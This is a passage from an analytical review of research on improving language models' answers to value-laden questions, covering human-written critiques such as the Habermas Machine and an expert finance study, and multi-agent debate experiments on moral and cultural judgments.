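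*RINI* (2026) has this design, although its task is to revise research proposals and has no ethical content. Each proposal claims a contribution that earlier work has already made. One method reads about that work and revises the proposal directly. RINI, the method under test, first examines which parts of the claimed contribution remain and then makes limited edits. Both methods get the same evidence about the earlier work, use the same model and start from the same 360 proposals, so the evidence can't explain a difference between them. A third method revises without the evidence, which helps show what the evidence adds.

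To adapt this to social norms, a researcher would retrieve entries for each draft and give both methods the same ones. The researcher would also add an arm with those entries in the first prompt, to test whether the critic does more than find them. A real system could not have found some of these entries before writing the draft.

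## Human-written critiques

A retriever can find published customs, but not the unpublished things a person knows about her own life. Suppose a family asks a model whether their grandmother should move to a care home, and the draft recommends the move because she wanders at night. The daughter who looks after her comments that the wandering stopped when the doctor changed a prescription, that she herself would rather give up her evenings than see her mother leave home, and that the draft treats safety as the only thing that matters.

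The comment about the prescription supplies a new fact. The one about her evenings reveals a preference of someone who will judge the revised answer. The comment about safety is a diagnosis of the draft, which a good model critic might also have made. The daughter could have put the fact and the preference in the first prompt if she had thought of them or the model had asked, but she needed a draft to write the diagnosis. If a revision based on all three comments is better, the improvement alone doesn't show which of them caused it.

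Experts add facts and professional standards, which they can sometimes write down in advance, as psychologists did for RESORT. People affected by an answer often can't write down what they care about in advance, because they may not know it until they read a draft that gets it wrong.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested human critiques on questions that divide people in Britain, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service. Their system at Google DeepMind, the Habermas Machine, writes statements that a group of people can endorse. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

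A group typically has five members, who never talk to one another. Each round takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. The machine reads the opinions and writes several candidate statements for the group.
3. Participants rate and rank the candidates, and a ranked-choice election picks the winner.
4. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
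5. The machine reads the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques, and writes revised candidates. Participants rate and rank these too.
6. Participants choose between the first winner and the revised winner.

The machine also runs a simulated election to choose which statement to show the group. A model with 70 billion parameters writes 16 versions, a smaller model predicts how each participant would rank them, and the group sees the version that would win. The larger model uses the critiques to write the versions, and the smaller one uses them to better predict what each person will accept.

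In total, 5,734 adults living in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. Most came from a crowdsourcing platform, but 200 formed a virtual citizens' assembly that matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status.

### What the critiques added

In the three main experiments, 1,692 people in 349 groups completed 1,047 rounds. They preferred the revised statement to the first one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for length, and the citizens' assembly also preferred the revised statements.

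People compared a draft with its revision, which is direct human evidence of a kind that most studies of critique lack. But they might have preferred the revision only because they saw it later and wanted to believe that the several minutes they spent writing a critique had improved it.

Tessler and colleagues tested this with another 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, so everyone put in the same time and effort. The participants then ranked statements from two versions of the machine, one that was given the critiques and one that wasn't. They ranked the statements informed by critiques higher, again after controlling for length.

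The researchers report a coefficient of 0.34 for this effect. If it comes from the kind of logistic model they used elsewhere in the paper, participants ranked the statement informed by critiques higher about 58% of the time. That would be a smaller preference than in the main experiments, so effort or order may have contributed to the larger preference there. The comparison is rough because the participants and the task were different.

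The control is strong because both versions of the machine had the opinions and chose among candidates by predicting what each participant would like. Since the critiques still helped, they must have contained information that the system could not infer from the opinions alone.

It is less clear whether the participants could have supplied this information at the start. Their opinions averaged only 65 words. Suppose a participant supports letting people vote at 16, and adds in her critique that this should apply only to local elections. She may have thought so all along, and a longer opinion might have included it. But no participant could have complained that the statement makes a divided group sound united before reading it. To separate these cases, the researchers could have asked some groups to spend the critique period expanding their opinions without seeing a statement. If the machine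 had then written statements as good as those it wrote using critiques, the extra information would explain the gain.

The participants were also judging revisions of a text they had criticised themselves. That is appropriate for a statement meant to satisfy the group, but it doesn't show whether anyone else would think the revision better. Another 155 people rated some of the machine's statements as outsiders, but they compared them with statements by human mediators, in an experiment with no critique round.

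In that experiment, groups preferred the machine's statements to the human mediators' 56% of the time, which is the study's best-known result. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, and they never saw a critique. The result is therefore about how well the machine summarises opinions. The figures relevant to critique are the 58% and the 64% to 68%.

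### Minority views in the revised statements

A statement that most of a group likes could simply ignore the minority. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues placed every opinion and statement on a line between "disagree" and "agree", using a model that converts text into vectors. They then estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority:

s = w · m + (1 − w) · M

Here s is the statement's position, m and M are the average positions of the minority and the majority, and w is the minority's weight. If w equals the minority's share of the group, the statement represents both sides in proportion to their size.

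On average, the minority made up 29% of a group. The first statements gave it a weight of 0.29, and the revised statements gave it 0.36. The shift is modest. On a scale from 0 (disagreement) to 1 (agreement), if the majority averages 0.9 and the minority 0.1, a typical first statement would be at about 0.67 and a typical revision at about 0.61. The measure is also noisy, since the position of people's written opinions explained only 41% of the variation in how strongly they said they agreed or disagreed.

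The researchers suggest that the first statement appeals mainly to the majority, so the minority objects more, and the Habermas Machine revises the statement in response. The same would probably happen with any critiques from people who have a stake in the answer. People who like a draft have little to say about it, so a reviser that acts on every comment will tend to favour people who don't. In the Habermas Machine, everyone then votes on the revision, which limits the influence of a few critics. A company that rewrites its chatbot's answers in response to complaints has no such check unless it also asks the people who didn't complain.

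Whether the extra weight is a fault depends on one's values. Someone who thinks a statement should mirror the group would call 0.36 too high, but it might be too low for those who think outvoted people deserve extra consideration. A designer can raise it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) mention in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that an earlier version of the system was tested with several rules for combining preferences, from counting everyone equally to counting only the most dissatisfied participant.

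Although the text gave the minority more than its share, the participants themselves were somewhat more likely to join the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

### Whether agreement is the right aim

Several critics object to the machine's purpose. In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues that finding statements people will endorse is not deliberation, which also involves exploring conflicts between values. In his view, people come to understand one another's values through the disagreements and emotional reactions that the machine spares them. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) similarly argues that the design overemphasises agreement and reduces people to producing and evaluating opinions. *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*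 (Volpe) questions the nature of machine-generated agreement. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), Volpe also points out that Habermas himself did not argue for structuring deliberation towards consensus.

Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the researchers built the machine to move people towards agreement and then counted agreement as success. This is only partly fair, because they trained the machine to write statements that people would endorse and measured changes in people's own opinions separately. They scored each group by the gap between the percentages who agreed and disagreed with a proposal, so an 80–20 split scores 60. This gap grew by about eight points after people used the machine, but did not change in groups that only read one another's opinions. Noema is right that the paper presents the convergence as a benefit,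 although people can also converge on a bad idea.

Tessler and colleagues anticipated the objection in the original paper. They reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair, even if they disagree with parts of it. In the 2026 paper, they define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. A good statement might describe where the group agrees and disagrees, as a starting point for a vote or a negotiation.

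This answers the charge that the machine has to hide disagreement, but it does not show that the machine will report disagreement when it should. The system chooses statements by predicted approval, so it will name a conflict only if people are likely to approve of a statement that names it. The researchers themselves warn that the same method could produce short, bland statements for much larger groups. Zaghouani proposes requiring every statement to include a line on unresolved conflicts and letting participants challenge any clause that misrepresents their views, but has not tested this.

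Sætra also complains that the study did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another. Tessler and colleagues accept that private, anonymous exchanges offer little chance to build trust or empathy. They add that participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. People can learn what others think without coming to respect them, so Sætra's question remains open.

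Approval is an even less suitable goal for a chatbot's advice. If a nurse asks whether to tell a patient about a terminal diagnosis, the patient, the family and the hospital's lawyer might all endorse an answer saying that honesty and compassion both matter, even though it wouldn't help the nurse decide what to do. Critiques from all three could still improve the answer by showing what each stands to lose, but their joint approval would be a poor test of whether it had improved.

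Human critics can also be wrong or insincere. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so if a participant's critique contains a false claim about asylum law, the claim may end up in the group's statement. Tessler and colleagues warn that participants who understand the system could misstate their views to influence the result. For example, someone who mildly dislikes a statement might write a furious critique in the hope of changing it more.

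### Written comments compared with votes

Writing a critique takes longer than choosing the best of several answers, so a developer needs to know how much a written critique adds. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, compared the two methods at Microsoft. The task was to write financial briefs about public companies and did not involve ethical questions. A typical query was for T-Mobile US's average profit margin over five years.

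Three chat models answered each of 520 queries. The researchers recruited 411 finance and business professionals, who saw the three answers side by side, voted for the best, and wrote what they liked about it and what would make it better. This method, called SME-C (for "subject matter expert critique"), produced 3,853 critiques, each of which took under five minutes.

A language model then revised the answers to 419 of the queries in two ways. In the critique-based version, it received a summary of the experts' comments on each query. In the vote-based version, it was told only which answer had won and which had lost. It inferred what made the winner better and revised using its own idea of best practice.

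In the final test, another 100 professionals rated the winning answers to 50 queries alongside both revisions, without knowing which was which. The table shows average ratings out of 10, including those for the categories closest to questions of value (compliance and culture) and for two where revision helped.

| Queries | Original | Revised from comments | Revised from votes | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
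| All | 6.87 | 7.33 | 7.29 | 500 |
| Financial performance | 6.75 | 7.48 | 7.34 | 209 |
| Technology and integration | 5.20 | 7.20 | 6.00 | 10 |
| Compliance, risk and legal | 7.73 | 7.22 | 7.32 | 37 |
| Culture and people | 6.93 | 6.56 | 7.44 | 41 |

Both kinds of revision beat the original, and the experts rated them about the same. The 0.04-point difference between them could easily be due to chance. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way, so the comments could account for anywhere from none to half of the 0.46-point gain.

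Experts' written comments changed how the model revised its answers. Revisions based on comments received the highest average rating for 22 of the 50 queries, the originals for 18 and revisions based on votes for 10. Ling and colleagues found that the best of the comment-based revisions were better organised and had more relevant detail. The vote-based method was better at cutting. It reduced one rambling answer from 1,643 words to 478, while the comment-based method kept much of the irrelevant material. The comment-based method may have cut less because the experts seldom asked for cuts. In the pilot round, only 6% of evaluations asked for a shorter answer, while 20% asked for better headings and 18% for summaries or tables.

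A developer could put such common requests in the first prompt, so much of the gain may not have required a critique. The researchers turned the comments into a rubric that includes these requests, but they did not test whether a model given the rubric at the start would write answers as good as the revisions.

They also did not test direct revision, so the value of the votes is uncertain too. A model might improve the answer about as much by relying on its own idea of best practice, without knowing which answer had won. The vote-based model also read the two losing answers, which may have contained facts that the winner lacked. The comparison is therefore between the experts' words and a combination of votes, extra text and the model's own judgement.

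Suggestions for improvement were also short, averaging 12 words. About a tenth were blank, and nearly a quarter had five words or fewer. The experiment shows that a few hurried words from each of several professionals add little that a model can't infer from their votes. A considered paragraph from someone who knows the subject well might add more.

Revision helped weak answers most. The poorest originals gained up to 4 points, while those rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 on average. Some of this is a statistical artefact. Each query had only about ten ratings, so some originals scored unusually low or high because of who rated them, and their revisions would tend to score closer to the average even if the quality hadn't changed. But the researchers also saw that restructuring strong answers blurred their specific points, which is a reason not to revise a good draft, whoever wrote the critique.

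### Why finance may not transfer to ethics

A vote is enough when a model can guess the reason for it. Finance professionals largely agree on what a brief is for, so when all nine experts preferred the T-Mobile answer with a table of profit margins, a model could reasonably infer that they like tables. The final test used the 50 queries on which the experts had agreed most, which made such guesses easier. The researchers caution that the gains may not carry over to queries where experts disagreed.

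People often disagree about value-laden answers, and their choices alone don't show their reasons, as Bell and colleagues argued in their work on Grounded Constitutional AI. Two readers might both prefer an answer telling the nurse to speak to the patient first, one because the patient has a right to know and the other because the family would handle the conversation badly. A revision that stated patients' rights more firmly would suit only the first reader, and one sentence of explanation from the second could have prevented it.

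Comments did not appear to be more useful in the two categories closest to questions of value. For queries on culture and people, the comment-based revisions scored 0.88 points below the vote-based ones, and for compliance queries both kinds scored below the original. But each category contained only a handful of queries, all about companies, so this is very weak evidence about moral advice.

In the finance study, the raters had not written the comments, so a critic's personal taste could raise the scores only if other professionals shared it. The gain therefore mostly reflects common standards. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the critics also judged the revisions, so a revision could succeed by satisfying their particular preferences. The critiques may have helped more there because they revealed what these judges wanted. It is therefore risky to infer from these experiments that one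 person's critique would improve an answer for a stranger.

A single experiment could test whether human critiques help by supplying new facts, revealing preferences or diagnosing faults. Before the model writes anything, the people affected would answer questions about their circumstances and what matters to them, and their answers would go into the first prompt. They would then critique the draft, and the model would revise it. If the revision was no better than the draft, their critiques in other settings would be useful mainly for facts and preferences that the model could have asked for. If it was better, the researcher would show both versions to the critics and to other people in a similar position. If only the critics preferred the revision, that would suggest they had revealed a further preference after seeing the draft. If the others preferred it too, that would point to a real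 fault that the critics had diagnosed.

None of the seven evaluation experiments with the Habermas Machine had a model write the critiques in the participants' place, and the finance study had no model critic either. Adding a model critic would show whether a person had to make the diagnosis. Saunders and colleagues found that a model's own critiques improved its revisions of summaries only slightly, so a human critic might have an advantage even without private information.

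### Training models on people's critiques

People can't comment on every answer a chatbot gives, but a model can learn from the comments they have written. *HelpSteer3* (2025) collects such data from more than 7,000 people in over 80 regions. Some wrote feedback on how helpful a model's answer was, and separate groups used that feedback to edit the answer. The questions, some of them in languages other than English, were general or about science and coding, so most of the material is not about ethics.

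Having one person write a critique and another edit the answer is a stricter test of the critique than having one person do both. If the daughter in the care home example edited the answer herself, she could fix problems she hadn't mentioned in her comments. A stranger would have only her comments to work from, and if she wrote "too cold", he would have to guess which sentence she meant.

The researchers used the data to train one model to write feedback and another to edit. For a new question, the system can write several answers, pieces of feedback and edits, and *HelpSteer3* reports that generating more of each improves the result. The human critics finish their work before the user asks anything. A feedback model trained this way can learn to notice what people often object to, perhaps including advice that considers only safety, but it would have to ask the daughter to learn that this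 grandmother has stopped wandering at night.

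## Multi-agent debate on ethical questions

A model that has overlooked someone's interests may notice them when it reads another model's answer. Suppose a user asks whether to stop lending money to a brother who gambles and has two young children. One model advises the user to stop, to protect their savings. Another suggests paying the children's school costs directly. If the first model reads this answer, it can add the children to its own. In multi-agent debate, several agents, which may be different models or copies of one model, exchange answers in this way:

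1. Each agent answers the question independently.
2. Each agent reads some or all of the other answers, and in some versions writes feedback on them.
3. Each agent revises its answer or keeps it. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat for several rounds.
4. If the agents agree, the debate ends. Otherwise they vote or a judge model decides. With longer texts, a model may combine the answers.

Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, also describes votes weighted by each agent's reported confidence. In one comparison, a version that corrected for misjudged confidence did slightly better than a simple majority vote.

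Debate can also fail to improve an answer, or make it worse. Copies of one model will probably all overlook the same considerations, such as how a decision affects children, so none of them would point out the omission. An agent may also drop a good answer just because the others gave a different one.

### Debate compared with voting

Voting can improve accuracy without any discussion. If five agents each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 68% of the time. A debate among five agents that ends in a vote also gets this benefit, so a fair test compares it with a vote over the same number of independent answers. In Huang and colleagues' mathematics experiment, voting was more accurate than debate.

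Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two effects on seven language benchmarks. Voting accounted for most of the improvement that researchers usually credit to debate. To explain this, they modelled debate as a random process. If pₜ is an agent's belief in the correct answer after round t, then in their model

E[pₜ₊₁ | everything up to round t] = pₜ

A process with this property is called a martingale. An agent that is 60% sure of the right answer may become more or less sure after the next round, but on average it will still be 60% sure. Debate alone therefore doesn't raise expected accuracy. Choi and colleagues could improve accuracy by changing the process so that agents were more likely to move towards a correction.

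The result may not carry over to ethical advice. If most of the first answers ignore the brother's children, a vote discards an answer that mentions them, whereas a debate can lead the other models to include them. A majority is also less informative when a question has no agreed answer, because it shows only which answer the models tend to give.

### Cultural norms with an answer key

Some value-laden questions have agreed answers. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) used about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. A model had to say whether the behaviour in each story was acceptable in that country, unacceptable, or neither. The prompt included the relevant rule of etiquette in every setup except one baseline.

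Two models, both with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each gave a verdict and a short explanation, commented on the other's, and then gave a final verdict. If they still disagreed, a judge model with 27 billion parameters decided. The researchers tried all 21 pairings of seven models from different developers. The table shows average accuracy.

| Setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One small model, no rule | 48.6% |
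| One small model, with the rule | 66.9% |
| The same, after reflecting on its own answer | 68.9% |
| Debate, choosing at random if the models still disagree | 71.8% |
| Debate, with the judge deciding if they still disagree | 76.3% |
| The judge model alone, with the rule | 79.2% |

The rule accounts for about two-thirds of the rise from 48.6% to 76.3%. Debate added 4.9 points to the accuracy of one model with the rule, and the judge added another 4.5. But the judge did better when it answered the questions itself, so anyone who could run the judge had little reason to use debate. The best pairs reached 79.7%, but the researchers could identify them only after seeing the results.

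Debate is more accurate than a vote between two independent answers. If two models answered separately and a program chose at random whenever they disagreed, their accuracy would equal the single-model average of 66.9%. But a debate takes six responses, and Ki and colleagues did not test a vote over six independent answers.

One comparison, using Llama-3 and Gemma-2, set debate against two rounds of reflecting alone, which took about as long. Llama-3 scored 67.8% after reflection and 66.5% after debate, while Gemma-2 scored 74.2% and 76.7%. Their average was 71.0% with reflection and 71.6% with debate. The pair's final accuracy with the judge was 79.7%, so nearly all of its apparent advantage came from the judge. Further rounds of debate did not help, and final accuracy after two to five rounds was between 78.5% and 79.5%.

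The debaters' opening verdicts were right at most 57.5% of the time, well below the 66.9% that the same models achieved when the prompt asked only for a verdict. The opening prompt for the debate also asked for an explanation, which may have lowered their accuracy. Part of the improvement from debate made up for this low starting accuracy.

Even so, the rise from 57.5% to about 72% during the debate is larger than expected if beliefs followed a martingale. This may be because both models had the rule in front of them, so a model that had misapplied it could correct the mistake once the other pointed it out. The models also made different mistakes. When they answered separately, an average of 81.9% of the questions got a right answer from at least one model in a pair.

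Debate made accuracy slightly more even across cultures. With one model, accuracy for a cultural group was on average 96.0% of accuracy for the English-speaking countries. This rose to 96.9% with self-reflection and 97.2% with debate. All these figures measure agreement with the benchmark's labels, and no one judged the models' explanations. A model that correctly labels a guest's behaviour as rude might still give the guest poor advice about how to apologise.

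### How the order of speaking changes verdicts

For *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) picked 1,000 posts on which readers disagreed most from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated who was to blame for up to four rounds. They could blame the writer, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information.

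In simultaneous debate, two models gave their verdicts without seeing each other's, and exchanged them only if they disagreed. The table shows how often each model changed its first verdict.

| Model | Opponent | Changed verdict, all dilemmas | Changed verdict, where they first disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Claude | 3.1% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini | 0.6% | 1% |
| Claude | GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 83% |
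| Claude | Gemini | 34.1% | 73% |
| Gemini | GPT-4.1 | 41.2% | 89% |
| Gemini | Claude | 33.3% | 71% |

When GPT-4.1 and Gemini debated and agreed, it was almost always on GPT-4.1's opening verdict, so a developer could have gotten nearly the same verdicts by asking GPT-4.1 alone.

In sequential debate, the second model reads the first one's verdict before giving its own. GPT-4.1 conformed easily in this format. When Claude went first, the two agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with 66.1% when neither had seen the other's verdict. GPT-4.1 also changed its verdicts more often than in simultaneous debate, but the revision rate doesn't capture most of its conformity, because a model that copies the first speaker's verdict from the start has no earlier verdict to change.

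Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to the debates to measure this conformity. When another model had already given a verdict in the same round, GPT-4.1's odds of choosing that verdict rose by a factor of 9.2, Gemini's by 5.2 and Claude's by 1.03. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise choose a verdict 20% of the time, seeing another model choose it first would raise this to about 70%. Having chosen a verdict in the previous round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of repeating it by 8.3, so it followed other models more readily when it had not yet committed to a verdict.

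Claude hardly conformed within a round. When GPT-4.1 went first, the two agreed in the first round only about 40% of the time, less often than when they answered separately. Apparently, seeing GPT-4.1's verdict made Claude more likely to disagree.

The speaking order could also change the verdict on the person who wrote the post. When all three models debated in turn, they agreed on almost every dilemma. With GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, they blamed the other party in over 70% of cases, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. The dilemmas were the same, so the models' agreement is poor evidence that they had found the right verdict. A vote over independent verdicts would at least not depend on the speaking order.

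The debate prompt itself affected one model, Gemini. It blamed only the other party in about 27% of dilemmas when it answered alone, but in about half in the first round of a simultaneous debate, before it had read anything from its opponent.

The models may have learned from one another's arguments. An automatic classifier listed the values in each explanation, and when Claude or Gemini changed its verdict, it often adopted values that GPT-4.1 had raised, such as personal autonomy. GPT-4.1 may have pointed out an interest the other model had neglected, or the model that switched to GPT-4.1's verdict may have copied its reasons as well.

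Changing a verdict also doesn't necessarily make it more consistent. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict more often than any other model (45% of the time), yet its debates most often ended without agreement. The researchers ran each debate only once, so they can't say how often repeating a debate would produce the same verdict. They also can't say whether the verdicts improved, since the forum's readers were divided and nobody rated the models' explanations.

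### Groups of models accept more harm

Debate can also push moral judgments in one direction. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models dilemmas about harming someone for the greater good and had them rate how acceptable the harm was on a scale from 1 to 7. Each model first rated the dilemmas alone. Two or three copies of the same model then discussed each dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgment.

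Groups of models were more willing than models alone to accept harm in personal dilemmas, where someone harms another person directly, such as by pushing one person to their death to save five. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great in a group as alone. Discussion made no significant difference in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person to save five. All six models shifted in the same direction. Gemma 3 shifted the most, and GPT-4.1 shifted the least and only in groups of three.

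Human groups shift this way too, but probably for a different reason. Earlier research attributes the human shift to greater attention to consequences. The shift in the models' answers instead seemed to come from less weight on moral rules or more impartiality between strangers and familiar people, depending on the model.

The copies of each model had the same training and the same dilemma, so none of them could bring in facts that the others lacked. If debate only moved beliefs at random, or only averaged independent ratings, the average rating should have stayed about the same. Something about the discussion must have moved the ratings, but not necessarily the presence of other agents. The models that rated alone did not go through six rounds of discussion, and a single model might shift in the same way if it reconsidered its rating six times.

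Someone who thinks saving the most lives always comes first may see the shift as an improvement, while a doctor whose duty is to the patient in front of her would probably see it as a fault. An ethics expert checked a small sample of the arguments and found them coherent and in line with the ratings. The shift is therefore unlikely to be just confusion, but the check can't establish whether the groups' judgments were better.

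### Agents with assigned points of view

If identical agents learn little from one another, a developer can give them different instructions. *Gradual Vigilance and Interval Communication* (GVIC; Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt at this, gave five copies of a model different levels of vigilance. The least vigilant agent assumed that a request was harmless and tried to be useful, while the most vigilant assumed that it was dangerous and concentrated on preventing harm. In the paper's example, a user who loves crocodiles asks where to buy one as a pet. The least vigilant agent might explain how to get one, while the most vigilant would refuse and warn of the danger.

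Each agent read the answers of two others in each round. For example, with the agents numbered from 1 (least vigilant) to 5 (most vigilant), agent 1 read the answers of agents 3 and 5. The researchers spaced out the answers because agents with similar vigilance tend to give similar ones. After three rounds, the system combined the answers. GPT-4 compared the combined answers with those from a single agent and from an ordinary debate, using 100 questions from each of four datasets. The table shows the results with GPT-3.5 as the debating model.

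| Questions | Against one agent: won / tied / lost | Against ordinary debate: won / tied / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | 52 / 41 / 7 | 37 / 51 / 12 |
| Requests that test harmlessness | 58 / 31 / 11 | 50 / 36 / 14 |
| Requests that test helpfulness | 48 / 26 / 26 | 40 / 30 / 30 |
| Attempts to provoke bad behaviour | 56 / 33 / 11 | 40 / 47 / 13 |

GVIC clearly did better than ordinary debate on the three safety datasets. Its lead on helpfulness was small enough to be due to chance, although it also had a small lead with the other four models that Zou and colleagues tested.

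In a further test on harmful instructions, giving agents different levels of vigilance helped much more when each agent read only two spaced-out answers than when it read all the others. With two answers, the different levels raised the margin over a single agent from 27 to 45 percentage points, and losses hardly changed. When every agent read all the others, the margin rose only from 18 to 21 points and losses rose from 9% to 14%, presumably because the low-vigilance agents contributed harmful advice that the debate failed to remove.

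Levels of vigilance lead the model to consider both innocent and dangerous readings of the request, but they add no facts about crocodiles. A single prompt could contain the same instruction. The model could write an answer for each reading and then combine the two, which would take three responses. GVIC takes five first answers, fifteen revisions and a final synthesis. The researchers did not test the simpler method or choosing the best of twenty independent answers.

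Their own theory does not settle the matter. They prove only that the final answer cannot be more useful than the most useful answer any agent could give, or more harmless than the most harmless one. These upper limits apply equally to choosing among independent answers. There may also be no single answer that reaches both limits, since the most useful reply about crocodiles might name a seller and the most harmless might refuse to.

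Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, went further by training a 14-billion-parameter model on debates between opposing points of view. They used 1,100 dilemmas written by another model and 25 pairs of personas, such as one that wants to cut costs and one that wants the highest quality. For each dilemma, training works as follows:

1. The model takes one persona and a frozen copy of it takes the other.
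2. They negotiate for up to seven turns, and a judge model decides after each turn whether they have agreed on a concrete plan.
3. The first agent writes a final answer, which the judge scores from 0 to 5. If the agents did not agree, the score is 0.
4. After eight negotiations, training makes the dialogue from those that scored above average more likely.

The score measures "Collective Agency", the researchers' own standard, which rewards answers that expand knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. GPT-5.2 then compared the trained model with the original and with a model trained on the same standard without negotiation. It judged how well the answers resolved the conflict and met the standard. The win rates in the table leave out comparisons in which the judge's preference depended on the order of the answers.

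| Comparison | Resolving conflicts | The standard, on conflicts | The standard, on open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to negotiate, against original | 63.0% | 62.2% | 63.4% |
| Trained to negotiate, against trained alone | 72.8% | 51.4% | 40.4% |
| Trained alone, against original | 41.8% | 58.0% | 68.7% |

Training the model through negotiation made it better at resolving conflicts, whereas training it by itself made it worse. But the model trained by itself was trained on open questions instead of dilemmas, which may explain its worse performance. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of negotiation from that of exposure to dilemmas or opposing personas.

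The experiment also can't show whether negotiation improves an answer, because the original model negotiated on the conflict questions too. The 63.0% comes from comparing trained negotiators with untrained ones. The experiment lacks a comparison with a model that gets both personas in its first prompt and either answers directly or writes several such answers and picks one.

In one test question, a client tells a therapist about a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent's persona is meant to protect the client's confidentiality, and the other's to seek justice for the prisoner. The question already describes both concerns, so the personas may add little beyond ensuring that neither gets dropped.

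In the trained model's answer, the therapist should guide the client towards confessing voluntarily. GPT-5.2 preferred this to the original model's proposal of an anonymous process run by a legal intermediary, partly because the original answer was too confident that the prisoner would be freed. But the trained model's answer also states that its approach "ensures the innocent person is exonerated", which is untrue if the client refuses to confess. The therapist would then still face the dilemma of choosing between the client and the prisoner.

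The reward may encourage such answers. An agent that holds out because the other side's plan is unjust scores zero, while one that accepts a vague compromise can score up to 5. During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and agreement came sooner. The researchers caution that quicker agreement may reflect premature compromise, and list human evaluation as future work.

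Personas also lack the private knowledge that made people's critiques useful in the Habermas Machine. An agent assigned to speak for the gambler's children can bring the children up in the debate, but it has no access to the fact that their grandmother already pays for school.

To find out whether debate itself helps, a researcher could give three systems the same amount of computation and the same list of interests to consider. The first would write several answers independently and choose the best. The second would write each answer from a different assigned viewpoint, then combine them without any exchange. The third would have agents with the same viewpoints debate, then combine their final answers in the same way. A difference between the first two would show the joint effect of assigning viewpoints and combining answers, and a difference between the last two would show the effect of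 the exchange. The readers who compare the answers should include people who side with the brother and people who side with the user, because an answer that only one group prefers may differ only in whose side it takes.
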